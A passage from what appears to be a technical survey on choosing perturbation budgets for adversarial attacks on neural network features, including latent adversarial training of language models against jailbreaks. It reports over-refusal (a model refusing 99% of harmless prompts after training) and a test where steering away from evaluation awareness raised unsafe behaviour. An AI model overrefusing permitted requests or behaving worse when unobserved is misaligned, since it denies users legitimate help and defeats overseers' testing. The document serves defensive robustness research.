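for every x and δ, so it limits how much the encoder can stretch any change. With an input budget of ε, the feature budget is Lε.

For a linear layer under the l_2 norm, the smallest such L is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of the weight matrix. In the example it is 3, which gives the ball of radius 0.3. ReLU has a constant of 1, and the constants of successive layers multiply, so the budget is ε times the product of the spectral norms of the layers up to the cut.

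Multiplying the layers' spectral norms gives the true maximum stretch only if the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, the layers diag(3, 0.2) and diag(0.2, 3) together multiply both inputs by 0.6, so an input budget of 0.1 can move the features by at most 0.06. But the product of their spectral norms is 9, which gives a feature budget of 0.9. Ten layers with a spectral norm of 2 each have a product of 1,024, even if no real perturbation grows nearly that much.

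Nasir and colleagues use the same layer-by-layer inequality and say that a layer with a spectral norm above 1 amplifies the perturbation. Such a layer can amplify some perturbations, but not necessarily all of them. The layer in the example triples a change in the first input and nearly erases a change in the second.

A local Lipschitz constant, which covers only the neighbourhood of one input, can be much smaller than the global one. Kumari and colleagues estimated it by adding noise to an input, or to the features of a layer, and taking the largest ratio of output change to input change. Random noise rarely points in the direction the network stretches most, so such estimates tend to be too low and don't guarantee a limit on the output change. Adversarial training lowered the estimate for the whole network, but not consistently for the part after a hidden layer.

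### Networks that never stretch a change

If L is 1, the feature budget Lε equals the image budget ε. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) mentions an early step towards networks with L = 1, the Parseval networks of 2017. Their training penalises large spectral norms to keep the network from expanding l_2 distances.

When the encoder is 1-Lipschitz, any input change of l_2 length up to ε moves the features by at most ε, which justifies using the same l_2 budget for the features. A proof that the head gives the right answer for every feature vector within ε of the original then guarantees that the whole network gives the right answer for every permitted input. Zhang and colleagues reused the image budget in split computing, but they attacked ordinary image classifiers, which are not constrained to be 1-Lipschitz.

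The ball contains every feature change that a permitted input change can cause, but it can also contain changes that none can cause. A successful attack on the features therefore doesn't show that any permitted image would succeed. Dividing the example's W by 3 makes it 1-Lipschitz, but it still scales the second input by only a fifteenth as much as the first, so the ball still has 15 times the area of the reachable set. The two sets match only if the layer stretches and shrinks nothing, as with a rotation, and a ReLU afterwards can make them differ again. PGD's failure to find a harmful perturbation in the ball also doesn't prove that none exists.

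A 1-Lipschitz encoder also doesn't make the network robust. Dividing W by 3 preserves the network's function only if the head's weights are multiplied by 3, which makes the head three times as sensitive to changes in the features.

The usual image budget is an l_∞ budget, which does not carry over unchanged when the features are a rotation of the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If each changes by 8/255 (0.031), the l_2 length of the change is 0.031 × √3,072 = 1.74. A rotation can concentrate the whole change in a single feature, which then moves 55 times as far as any input value did. An l_∞ budget of 0.031 on the features would exclude this perturbation, so the safe feature budget is an l_2 ball of radius 1.74.

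A residual block that outputs x + F(x) can have a Lipschitz constant of 2 even when F has a constant of 1, because a change in x and the resulting change in F(x) may point the same way. Averaging x and F(x) instead of adding them reduces the constant to at most 1.

### Bounding the reachable set from outside

A ball fits the ellipse badly because its radius is the same in every direction. A convex relaxation replaces the reachable set with a larger convex shape that need not be round. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) explains that relaxations work through the network layer by layer and produce a lower and an upper bound for every element.

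The simplest version, interval bound propagation, works as follows for an l_∞ image budget:

1. Give each pixel the interval from x_j − ε to x_j + ε.
2. At a linear layer, compute each feature's upper bound from the upper ends of inputs with positive weights and the lower ends of inputs with negative weights. Do the opposite for the lower bound, and add the bias to both.
3. At a ReLU, apply the ReLU to both ends of the interval.
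4. Continue to the layer where the perturbation will go in. The resulting intervals are the feature budget.
5. To attack the features, run PGD and clip each one to its own interval.

Suppose a feature is 3x₁ − 2x₂, the input is (0.5, 0.4) and each coordinate may change by up to ε = 0.1. The feature starts at 0.7. Its lower bound is 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2 and its upper bound is 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.2, so it may move by up to 0.5 in either direction.

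Fan and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*, note that these bounds require only two simple forward passes but can be loose. In the diagonal example they are exact, because each feature depends on one input. Rotating the two features by 45 degrees makes both depend mainly on the first input, so they rise and fall together. The intervals still allow one to rise while the other falls, and the resulting box has 8.5 times the area of the reachable set.

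*CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of methods for training provably robust networks, reports that the error of interval bounds grows exponentially. A stack of 45-degree rotations shows why depth is a problem. Each rotation leaves the size of the reachable set unchanged but makes the intervals √2 times as wide, so they are 32 times too wide after ten rotations and 1,024 times too wide after twenty.

Tighter shapes take more computation. Wong and Kolter use a convex polytope that contains every reachable activation and train the network to minimise the worst loss over it. Zonotopes, the shapes that boxes become under linear maps, handle the rotations exactly and need approximation only at the ReLUs.

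Balunovic and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, use such a convex relaxation in each training iteration. A verifier tries to certify the network with it, an adversary searches inside it for points that make certification fail, and the network then trains on those points. Fan and Li describe them as latent adversarial examples that lie inside zonotopes. The image budget and the current weights determine the zonotopes, so nobody chooses a separate feature budget. With an image budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the method gave 78.4% accuracy and a proof of robustness for 60.5% of images. The best concurrent results were 71.5% and 54.0%.

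*TAPS* (2023) does something similar with bounds that take less computation. It propagates intervals through the first part of the network and runs PGD inside the resulting box. The box contains features that no permitted input can produce, which makes the estimated loss too high. PGD may miss the worst point in the box, which partly offsets this error.

Running PGD inside a box of features is good for training, but it complicates measurement. PGD on actual images gives a loss no higher than the true worst case, and interval bounds give one no lower, but PGD inside the box may give a loss on either side. Any features it finds that cause a wrong answer may not be reachable from a permitted image, and if it finds none, it may have missed some that are. So the attack's success rate gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the network's robustness to permitted images.

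Researchers who use relaxations for training don't always keep the whole reachable set either. *CTBENCH* describes SABR, which runs PGD on the pixels and then propagates a small box around the image it found. The small box keeps the bounds tight but gives up the guarantee that they cover every permitted input. Fan and Li add that a lower loss on latent adversarial examples may not mean better certified robustness, and that Balunovic and Vechev needed several regularisers to achieve both.

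### Pixel distance and feature distance

Work on transferable attacks, which use one network to find adversarial images that also fool another, suggests that pixel distance and feature distance don't rise and fall together. If they did, one conversion factor per layer would be enough, and a propagated budget would be unnecessary.

Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, argue that a perturbation's norm is tied to its visibility in an image but not in a feature map. Their method starts from an existing adversarial image and looks for another within the same pixel budget whose features move further in roughly the same direction. With ResNet18 as the source network on CIFAR-10, this lowered DenseNet121's accuracy under attack from 35.1% to 30.4%, and GoogLeNet's from 45.1% to 37.7%. Both networks classified about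 95% of clean images correctly.

PGD maximises the loss rather than the movement of the features, so the measured shift can be well below the largest that the pixel budget permits. An attack that maximises ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ is a better way to estimate the radius of the reachable set.

However, features cannot always be moved further by multiplying a harmful shift by a factor γ. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) note that there may be no image within the pixel budget that produces the larger shift. They instead search for an image whose feature shift would still be harmful if divided by γ, which ensures that a real image produces the full shift. Compared with the method of Huang and colleagues, this raised the victim network's loss from 4.08 to 4.54 with a smaller feature perturbation. The direction of a feature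 perturbation can therefore matter more than its length, but a single radius limits only the length.

*Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that computes an image's features with the early layers of VGG-19, an image classifier, and changes the mean and standard deviation of each channel (a map of one feature's values across the image). A decoder then turns the changed features back into an image. The table gives the paper's average distances between the attacked images and the original photographs, for attacks on networks with adversarial training. "Decoder only" means encoding and decoding an image without attacking it.

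| Dataset and attack | Pixels, l_∞ | Pixels, l_2 | Features, l_∞ | Features, l_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.03 | 1.51 | 6.86 | 41.71 |
| CIFAR-10, decoder only | 0.19 | 1.85 | 4.29 | 25.13 |
| CIFAR-10, feature-space attack | 0.27 | 4.08 | 6.88 | 43.38 |
| ImageNet (targeted), PGD | 0.06 | 19.48 | 12.08 | 375 |
| ImageNet (targeted), decoder only | 0.87 | 44.98 | 8.26 | 193 |
| ImageNet (targeted), feature-space attack | 0.89 | 69.07 | 9.99 | 283 |

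On CIFAR-10, the feature-space attack's largest pixel change was nine times PGD's, but the feature distances were almost the same. The feature-space attack reduced accuracy to 7.05%, compared with 41.43% for PGD. On ImageNet, it changed the pixels much more than PGD did, but the features less.

These comparisons overstate the case in two ways. The decoder alone accounts for much of the pixel change, yet it lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 77.84% to 77.35%. Xu and colleagues also normalise the features before measuring them, by subtracting each channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. As the formula is written, these are the image's own mean and standard deviation, which the attack changes, so a perfectly executed attack would have a feature distance of zero. The table therefore mostly records error from the decoder and the encoder's response to it.

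The decoder rows still show that an image with a pixel change of 0.19 can be closer to the original in feature space, and far less harmful, than one with a pixel change of 0.03. A derived feature budget inherits any fault in the choice of permitted inputs. If the permitted inputs are the images within 8/255 of the original, the budget leaves out the style changes of Xu and colleagues, although people preferred the altered images to the originals in 41.9% of comparisons. But the measuring procedure would work just as well with colour changes or rotations as the permitted inputs.

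### Text and attackers inside the network

For text, the reachable set consists of separate points, because a language model accepts a finite number of prompts up to a given length and each produces one set of activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) studies activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations. The paper proves that, for realistically initialised and trained models with smooth activation functions, the steered activations almost surely don't match those of any prompt. This holds for random vectors and for the usual steering vectors, which are the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. Even if a vector is chosen to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely don't match at the next.

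Taken literally, the rule would then forbid nearly every perturbation of a language model's features, because the theorem concerns exact equality. It would forbid even random noise a billion times smaller than the activations, which would make no noticeable difference to the output. A budget should instead depend on how far the perturbed activations are from the nearest reachable ones. Mishra and colleagues provide some evidence about this distance. In three models, they tried to recover prompts from steered activations and to imitate the steering with many examples in the prompt, but neither method came close to matching the steered activations. Nobody can search all prompts, so others may come closer.

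The main objection to propagated budgets is that some attackers can change features without changing the input. In split computing, an attacker who alters features in transit over a radio link can change the example's second feature by 0.3 as easily as the first. Suppose the answer changes if the output, 0.1 times the first feature plus the second, falls by 0.2. Permitted input changes shift the output by at most 0.036, so they can't change the answer, but the attacker can do so by lowering the second feature by 0.2. A hostile car that shares features with other cars can also alter them directly.

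Reachability doesn't help the server much in catching such an attacker. The server never receives the original photograph, so it can only check whether some photograph could have produced the features it received. An attacker could pass that check by sending the features of a different photograph.

This objection limits where the rule applies but doesn't refute the rule. If a classifier's features never leave one computer and outsiders can only submit photographs, a perturbation that no photograph can cause is not a threat. Mishra and colleagues make the same distinction for language models. Anyone who holds a model's weights can steer it, so steering attacks are a danger for open models. But a successful steering attack doesn't prove that users of a closed model could get the same behaviour by prompting.

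Steering can still be informative about a closed model when it imitates a condition that might arise in use. Mishra and colleagues cite Anthropic's test of its Claude 4.5 model, which gave almost no unsafe responses under standard conditions. Steering that suppressed the model's awareness of being evaluated increased unsafe behaviour, to 8% in one trial. Real users might put the model in a similar state without reproducing those activations exactly, but a budget limited to the reachable set would have ruled out the test.

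## The case for setting the budget by its effect

With the budgets described so far, one chooses the size of the perturbation and then measures the damage it does. One can instead choose the amount of damage and solve for the size that causes it.

The argument for setting the budget by its effect on the output is that a perturbation's size in feature space has no meaning of its own, since one can rescale or mix a layer's features without changing what the model does. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) makes the same point about language models. By contrast, an output probability of 3% for "dog" means the same thing whatever units the features have.

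The effect to hold constant when choosing a budget depends on the application. It could be a change in the network's output, a visible change in an image, the power an attacker needs on a radio link, or an alarm from a detector.

### The smallest change that alters a prediction

Suppose the head is linear and gives each class a score. Let m be the margin, the correct class's lead over a rival, and let g be the gradient of that margin with respect to the features. A perturbation δ changes the margin by gᵀδ, so the shortest l_2 perturbation that closes it has length

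m / ‖g‖₂

and points directly against g. Under l_∞, one divides by the sum of the absolute values in g instead. With several rivals, one does this for each and takes the smallest result. In the earlier example with features (2, 1) and weights (1, −1), the margin is 1, so the smallest successful perturbation is 0.71 under l_2 and 0.5 under l_∞. If the head has several layers, the formula is only approximate, and an attack has to take a step, recompute the gradient and repeat.

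This method needs no ε, like the original search by Szegedy and colleagues. It gives a measurement for each input, so setting a single budget requires one more decision. The median over a test set, for example, is the size at which an ideal attack changes half of the predictions. Such a budget adjusts when the features are rescaled. Doubling all the class scores doesn't change it, because m and g both double.

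*APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) uses a random version of this measurement. It runs an image classifier many times on the same image, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ after every activation function, and counts how often the classifier gives each answer. The "escape noise" is the smallest σ at which the original answer's share drops to half or less. One typical photograph of a horse kept its label at σ = 0.2, while the answers for an unusual one shifted towards "bird" and "airplane". Average escape noise hardly changed during training, although the network's confidence kept rising.

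Comparing images within one network this way is fair because every image gets the same σ in the same layers. Ren and colleagues also compare networks and find that escape noise falls as the share of random labels in the training data rises. They interpret this as a sign of more fragmented decision regions, which may well be right. But networks trained on random labels could also have smaller activations, which would make the same σ a larger disturbance.

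### Limiting the change in the output probabilities

A perturbation can do harm without changing the top answer, especially in a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the change in the whole distribution. If the clean probabilities are p and the perturbed ones are q, it is

KL = Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k),

which is zero when p and q are equal. For small perturbations it has a simple approximation, which *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) derives as follows:

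1. The perturbation changes the class scores by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the features.
2. The divergence has its minimum, zero, at no change, so its first-order term vanishes. The second-order term for a change Δz in the scores is ½Δzᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Δz.
3. Substituting Jδ for Δz gives

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, with F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

F is the Fisher information at that layer. Limiting the divergence to κ then permits every δ with δᵀFδ ≤ 2κ. This is the Mahalanobis budget with F in place of Σ⁻¹, and it is also unaffected by invertible linear changes of coordinates. But it sets the tightest limits on directions that most affect the output, rather than on feature combinations that are rare in the data, so it doesn't assume that features matter in proportion to how much they vary.

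For a network with a single yes-or-no output, *Concept frustration* (2026) gives the closed form F = p(1 − p)ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the logit (the output before it becomes a probability). In the two-feature example, a logit of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, so p(1 − p) is 0.197. Under a KL limit of 0.01, the logit can change by √(0.02 / 0.197) = 0.32, which corresponds to an l_∞ budget of 0.16.

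The approximation can fail badly when the network is confident. If the output is 10, the probability is 0.99995 and p(1 − p) is 0.000045. The formula then allows the output to move by 21, but a fall of about 5.4 already brings the true divergence to the limit of 0.01, and a fall of 10 is enough to change the answer. Picozzi measured the divergence in 99 combinations of language model, depth and prompt. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and a range of 0.948 to 1.224, but the perturbations were small. For larger ones, it is safer to run the perturbed network, compute the actual divergence and shrink δ until the divergence is within the limit.

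In practice, the region a KL budget allows is far from a ball. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on activation steering, computed F exactly at four layers of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 768 features per token. The KL budget would be an l_2 ball if F were a multiple of the identity matrix, but at every layer F was more than 97% away from the closest such multiple. Its eigenvalues, which give the sensitivity in different directions, fell by a factor of over a million within the first few hundred, so the same KL limit permits perturbations over a thousand times longer in some directions than in others.

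Moving the features in some directions does not change the output. In the two-feature example, adding 100 to both features leaves the output at 1, so a KL budget permits it. In a deep network, such a large move would soon leave the region where the approximation holds. A KL budget therefore also needs either a norm limit or a small constant, scaled in proportion to F, added to F's diagonal.

The Fisher information F can also be used to calculate how large random noise must be to have the same effect as an adversary's perturbation. As *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) notes, small noise with covariance Σ causes an expected divergence of about ½tr(FΣ), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. An adversary with an l_2 budget of ε can cause a divergence of ½λε², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of F. Suppose a layer has 4,096 features, one eigenvalue accounts for nearly all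 of F's trace, and the noise is equally strong in every direction. The adversary then causes about 4,096 times as much divergence as noise of the same length, so the noise has to be about 64 times longer to cause the same divergence.

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) applies the same approximation to changes in the input. This gives pixels and features a common unit, which neither l_2 nor l_∞ provides.

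### Shrinking the budget for earlier layers

A cheaper way to account for downstream effects is to shrink the budget by a constant factor for each layer between the perturbation and the output. Li (2026), in *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning*, trains image classifiers while perturbing one hidden layer, and multiplies the l_2 budget at layer l by

β^(L−l), with β < 1,

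where L is the number of layers. At the default β = 0.7, a layer one step before the output gets 70% of the full budget and a layer four steps before it gets 24%.

Li argues that later layers amplify early perturbations. If K_l is the Lipschitz constant of everything after layer l, a perturbation of length ε changes the class scores by at most K_l ε, and K_l is typically larger for early layers. But K_l ε is only an upper bound and can greatly exceed the actual change. Passing through more layers also doesn't necessarily amplify a perturbation more. If every layer halves a perturbation, those made in early layers affect the scores least, so β should be greater than 1.

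The factor also doesn't adjust for units, since rescaling a layer changes its K_l but not β^(L−l). The factor is exactly right in one case, when every layer doubles both the features and any perturbation of them. Setting β = 0.5 then gives each layer the same budget as a fixed share of its activation norm would. In real networks, features and perturbations don't grow this evenly from layer to layer.

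The experiments are inconclusive. In Li's tests on a 110-layer ResNet, perturbing the first stage helped less than perturbing the third. The paper's explanation is that later layers overwrite the information, which is nearly the opposite of amplification. If the depth factor counted stages and was active in this comparison, the first stage had only half the third stage's budget, and that alone could explain the result.

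Ren and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time and found that noise in deeper layers spread the network's answers over more classes. They conclude that deeper layers are more sensitive, which would again contradict the depth factor. But a narrow spread doesn't mean the noise had little effect. In the same paper, very strong noise on the input makes the network give nearly the same answer to every image, and strong noise in an early layer might do the same. To find out, one would have to check whether the answers still depend on the image.

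A better method would be to measure each layer's sensitivity directly. Li already does something similar when choosing which layer to perturb, recording how much a perturbation at each candidate layer changes the loss. If a small trial perturbation changes the loss twice as much at one layer as at another, the first layer should get about half the second's budget.

### When the output no longer depends on the input

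Ren and colleagues also provide an upper limit. They prove that, with noise after every ReLU, the class scores take the form

σs + e,

where s depends on the weights and the noise but not on the image, and no entry of e can exceed a constant C in magnitude, however large σ becomes. Suppose that, for one draw of the noise, the leading class in s is ahead by m. The image can lower the leader's score by at most C and raise a rival's by at most C. Once σ exceeds 2C/m, the answer is therefore the same for every image. With C = 5 and m = 0.5, this happens above σ = 20.

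The constant C contains a product of layer norms, so the true threshold may be much lower, but one can also find it by experiment. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Ren and colleagues raised σ until the distributions of answers for different images were practically identical. Beyond that point, the attack success rate can't be used to judge an attack. A classifier whose answers don't depend on the image is right about 1% of the time on a balanced test with 100 classes, so about 99% of attacks will seem to succeed. Noise this strong can still be useful for inspecting a model, because in convolutional networks with a trojan, most runs with it gave the class that the trojan's author had chosen.

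An adversary reaches a similar limit with a much smaller perturbation. If two images from different classes have features 10 apart in l_2 norm, a budget of 5 is enough to move both to the midpoint, and no head can then classify both correctly. Similarly, if an attacker may turn every picture grey, no classifier can tell the pictures apart. Half the distance between the closest examples of different classes is therefore a sensible upper limit for training or testing a head, in whatever units the layer uses.

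### What a person would see

A decoder turns features back into an image, so a person can judge a change to the features by looking at the result. Čermák and Adam (2021), in *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, encode a photograph, perturb the features partway through the decoder, and give the decoded image to a classifier. They minimise the distance between the decoded images with and without the perturbation, while requiring the classifier to get the perturbed one wrong, so they need no ε for the features. The search can start from a picture of broccoli and move towards a dog, stopping before the classifier labels the image "dog".

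It does need a way to measure distance between images, and the choice affects which attack looks smallest. For untargeted attacks on an ordinary MNIST classifier, Čermák and Adam report these average distances:

| Attack | l_2 distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| On pixels, minimising l_2 | 7.85 | 1.77 |
| On decoder features, minimising l_2 | 15.28 | 1.49 |
| On decoder features, minimising Wasserstein | 20.87 | 0.08 |

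The Wasserstein distance measures how far the ink would have to move to turn one digit into the other. The attack with the largest l_2 distance has by far the smallest Wasserstein distance.

The layer perturbed determines the kind of change as well as its size. In photographs of a bird, perturbing the first of three decoder layers turned the bird completely black and the background uniform, while perturbing the third gave almost the same result as changing pixels.

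In this set-up, the classifier receives the decoded image. If an attacker instead perturbs a classifier's own hidden features, a decoder may return a natural-looking image even when no image produces those features. People who judge that image would be judging a different attack from the one on the classifier. Encoding the image again and comparing the result with the perturbed features would reveal the mismatch.

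A perceptual distance can substitute for the human viewer. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses one called LPIPS, which compares two images by their hidden features in an image classifier. At each position in each layer, LPIPS scales the vector of channel values to length 1. This scaling cancels any rescaling of a whole layer, but not of a single channel. LPIPS then divides each layer by the square root of its number of positions, joins the layers into one vector per image and takes the l_2 distance between the two vectors.

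To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original and an altered photograph for one second each and asked whether they were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. The share of "different" answers correlated closely with LPIPS computed from AlexNet (r = 0.94). The correlation is between averages for each attack at each strength, so it doesn't show that LPIPS predicts how visible a change to a single photograph is.

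People called 39% of the image pairs different at the conventional l_∞ budget of 8/255, 11% at 4/255, and 4.1% when the two images were identical. The study therefore lets us compare attacks at about equal visibility. The success rates below are for each attack against networks trained to resist it.

| Attack | Limit | Pairs called different | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, l_∞ | 8/255 | 39% | 55.7% |
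| Small spatial shifts (StAdv) | 0.1 | 37% | 55.4% |
| Colour changes (ReColorAdv) | 0.06 | 42% | 30.8% |
| LPIPS distance (LPA) | 1 | 45% | 100% |

The matching isn't always this close. Laidlaw and colleagues describe limits with the same label (small, medium or large) as similarly visible, but people noticed the medium colour change in 42% of pairs and the medium l_∞ change in 11%.

LPIPS would be easy to apply to perturbations of hidden features, since it already measures distance between hidden features. But the evidence for it, like the human study of quantile budgets, comes from features that real images produced. LPIPS distances also depend on the network used to compute them. Those from AlexNet tend to be about twice those from ResNet-50, so Laidlaw and colleagues used a limit of 0.5 for AlexNet and 0.25 for ResNet-50.

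New kinds of image perturbation raise the same question of units. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, attack a classifier by moving pixels slightly instead of changing their values, so a limit of 8/255 on the change in value has no meaning here. They instead limit how far each pixel may move, and choose 1% of the image's width, about 0.3 pixels in a CIFAR picture, as a reasonable trade-off between visual quality and effectiveness. One can check the effect on visual quality independently of the classifier, but not effectiveness, because setting the limit by effectiveness means choosing one at which the attack works.

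### Signal power and detection

On a radio link, the natural limit on a perturbation is its power. Suppose a phone sends its features as analogue signal strengths and an attacker's transmitter adds δ during transmission. The attacker's received power relative to the phone's is ‖δ‖₂² / ‖h‖₂², which engineers express in decibels. At −20 decibels, the attacker has 1% of the phone's power, so δ is 10% as long as h. A power budget is therefore a norm budget, with its percentage set by the physical power ratio.

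That percentage can be large. In open space, received power falls with the square of the distance. If an attacker has the same transmitter as the phone but is twice as far from the receiver, the attacker's signal arrives with a quarter of the power of the phone's, and δ can be half as long as h.

This reasoning doesn't suit an ordinary digital link, where the receiver recovers bits and corrects errors. On such a link, weak interference usually changes nothing, and strong interference destroys the message. An attacker who can forge messages can send any features, so power no longer limits δ.

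The remaining limit on such an attacker may be a detector. One chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, sets the detector's threshold on clean features, and permits every perturbation that stays below the threshold. This does not necessarily limit how far the features move. Suppose the detector flags a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when it goes beyond ±2.58, which happens for about 1% of clean inputs if the values are normally distributed. A feature at 2 can then rise by up to 0.58 or fall by up to 4.58 without being flagged.

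A smaller perturbation isn't always harder to detect either. Čermák and Adam looked at the last bit of each pixel, a standard check for hidden changes. On the ordinary MNIST classifier, the pixel attack scrambled the pattern of these bits, while their own attacks preserved it despite being at least about twice as large in l_2 norm. Against an adversarially trained classifier, the pixel attack preserved the pattern too. Detection therefore depends on both the attack and the network, and a budget based on one detector has to specify both.

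### Circularity

A budget set by an attack's success rate can't be used to compare success rates between layers. If a researcher adjusts ε at each layer until the attack succeeds on half of the images, all layers will have the same success rate by construction. The required values of ε still differ between layers, but they are in each layer's own units, so comparing them brings back the problem that the effect-based budget was meant to solve.

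A KL budget is partly circular for the same reason. With a yes-or-no output, moving the probability from 0.73 to 0.5 produces a divergence of 0.11, and moving it from 0.51 to 0.5 produces 0.0002, whichever layer the attacker perturbs. If the attacker can move the output far enough by perturbing any one of the layers, the same KL limit gives the same success rate at every layer. With many classes, some differences between layers remain, because part of a perturbation's divergence can come from changes that don't affect the top answer.

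The problem doesn't affect limits based on signal power, human judgement of an image, or a detector calibrated with clean data, because they can be set without knowing whether the attack succeeds. The midpoint limit also avoids it, since it uses only features and labels. LPIPS avoids it when a separate network computes the distance. But if the network under test computes the distance itself, as in one version of Laidlaw and colleagues' training method, training can change both the limit and the network's robustness.

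The budget can also be set by an effect on the output, as long as the experiment measures a different effect. In the *FishBack* experiments, Wang and colleagues steered language models towards a different verb form, such as "runs" instead of "run", until its share of the probability reached a set level between 0.3 and 0.9. They then measured how much each steering method disturbed the probabilities of unrelated words. In GPT-2 Small, a common method called CAA caused 1.42 times as much disturbance as theirs at the median, and another, ActAdd, caused 6.52 times as much. The two ratios come from different sets of cases, because a comparison counted only if both methods reached the target, which left 332 cases for CAA and 198 for ActAdd.

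A safety test could follow the same design. The tester would set the perturbation size at each layer so that random noise causes a KL divergence of 0.01 on ordinary text, then run an adversary at that size and count harmful replies. The count could still differ between layers, because the calibration used neither harmful requests nor an adversary.

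## The case for tuning the budget as a training setting

When people perturb hidden features to train a model, the perturbation only has to be useful, even if no attacker could cause it and no input would produce it. On this view, ε is a training setting like the learning rate or the strength of weight decay. Researchers train with several values, test each model in other ways, and keep the value that gave the best model. For a language model, they might count how many harmful requests it answers, how many harmless ones it refuses, and how many general knowledge questions it gets right.

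### What the radius does during training

Latent adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max L(f(g(x) + δ), y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ],

where θ includes the weights of both the encoder g and the head f. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training on the perturbed features does the rest.

At ε = 0 the adversary can do nothing. A larger ε gives it more options, so the best achievable training loss can only rise. Choosing ε to minimize the training loss would always give zero, so ε has to be chosen using separate tests.

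He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, add the loss on unperturbed features h, so the model minimises

L(h) + λ · max L(h + δ).

For a small l_2 budget, the maximum is about L(h) + ε‖∇L‖₂, where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the features. Substituting this and dividing by 1 + λ gives

L(h) + (λε / (1 + λ)) · ‖∇L‖₂.

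Training therefore penalises sensitivity to the features, and ε and λ together set the strength of the penalty. The factor is 0.5 when λ = 1 and ε = 1, and also when λ = 0.5 and ε = 1.5. This supports treating ε as a training setting, because changing λ can have the same effect as changing ε, at least while the budget is small.

Park and Lee (2021) use a separate step size for each layer of an image classifier in *Reliably Fast Adversarial Training via Latent Adversarial Perturbation*. A single backward pass already computes the gradient at every layer, so perturbing several layers at once costs almost nothing extra. The features of layer k move by η_k in the direction of the gradient's sign. To first order, this adds

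Σ η_k ‖∇_k L‖₁

to the loss, where ∇_k is the gradient with respect to layer k's features. With only one step, the step size η_k is also the l_∞ budget. It determines how heavily training penalises sensitivity at that layer, and it has to grow with the layer's features to keep the penalty the same.

If ε is too small, the adversary can't produce the bad behaviour, so the model learns little from resisting it. If ε is too large, the model can be trained to give both a refusal and a helpful answer for the same features. This conflict begins at half the distance between the features of harmful and harmless requests when training perturbs both, as it does for images of different classes, and at the full distance when training perturbs only the harmful requests' features.

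Safety training can make a model refuse too many harmless requests. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* reports results on 1,000 harmless prompts that look dangerous. The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them. It refused 99% after latent adversarial training on harmful requests, and 66% after the paper's own method, which trains on 66 statements about personality. Both trained models rarely answered harmful requests. The two methods also use different training data, so the comparison doesn't prove that a smaller radius would have helped. But anyone who tuned ε only to reduce harmful answers could end up with a model that refuses nearly all harmless prompts of this kind.

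### Radii in current use

Much of the current practice goes back to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024). They pair each prompt with a harmless and a harmful completion, add a set of benign examples, and use PGD to perturb the residual stream within an l_2 limit.

Two later papers that build on this work, the one on personality traits and *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, use a radius of 6.0. They also share 16 PGD steps, four weight updates after each search, nearly the same layers, and the same size of adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. The radius is probably an inherited default because so many other settings match, although the paper on personality traits reports that its settings were tuned on Qwen3-8B.

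Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, use latent adversarial training to keep models that answer questions about private documents from revealing the names, places and dates in them. Duddu and He perturb four layers, at about 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the model's depth, with a radius of 2.0. He and colleagues train language models to classify text, sweep layers and radii for each model, and report the best combination.

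The table includes results under GCG, an attack that uses gradients to find harmful tokens to add to a prompt.

| Work | Model | Where | l_2 radius | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | Gemma-2 2B and 9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B | Embedding, layers 8, 16, 24 | 6.0 | All four became safer |
| *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* | Qwen3-8B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | Embedding, layers 8, 16, 24, 30 | 6.0 | GCG success on Mistral-7B fell from 78% to 3% |
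| Duddu and He | Ministral-8B | Layers 7, 16, 25, 32 | 2.0 | Leaks under attack fell from 100% to 18% |
| Duddu and He | gemma-2-9b | Layers 8, 19, 29, 38 | 2.0 | From 100% to 11% |
| Duddu and He | OLMo-2-7B | Layers 6, 14, 22, 29 | 2.0 | From 57% to 16% |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 4 | 1.0 | GCG success fell from 97% to 2% |
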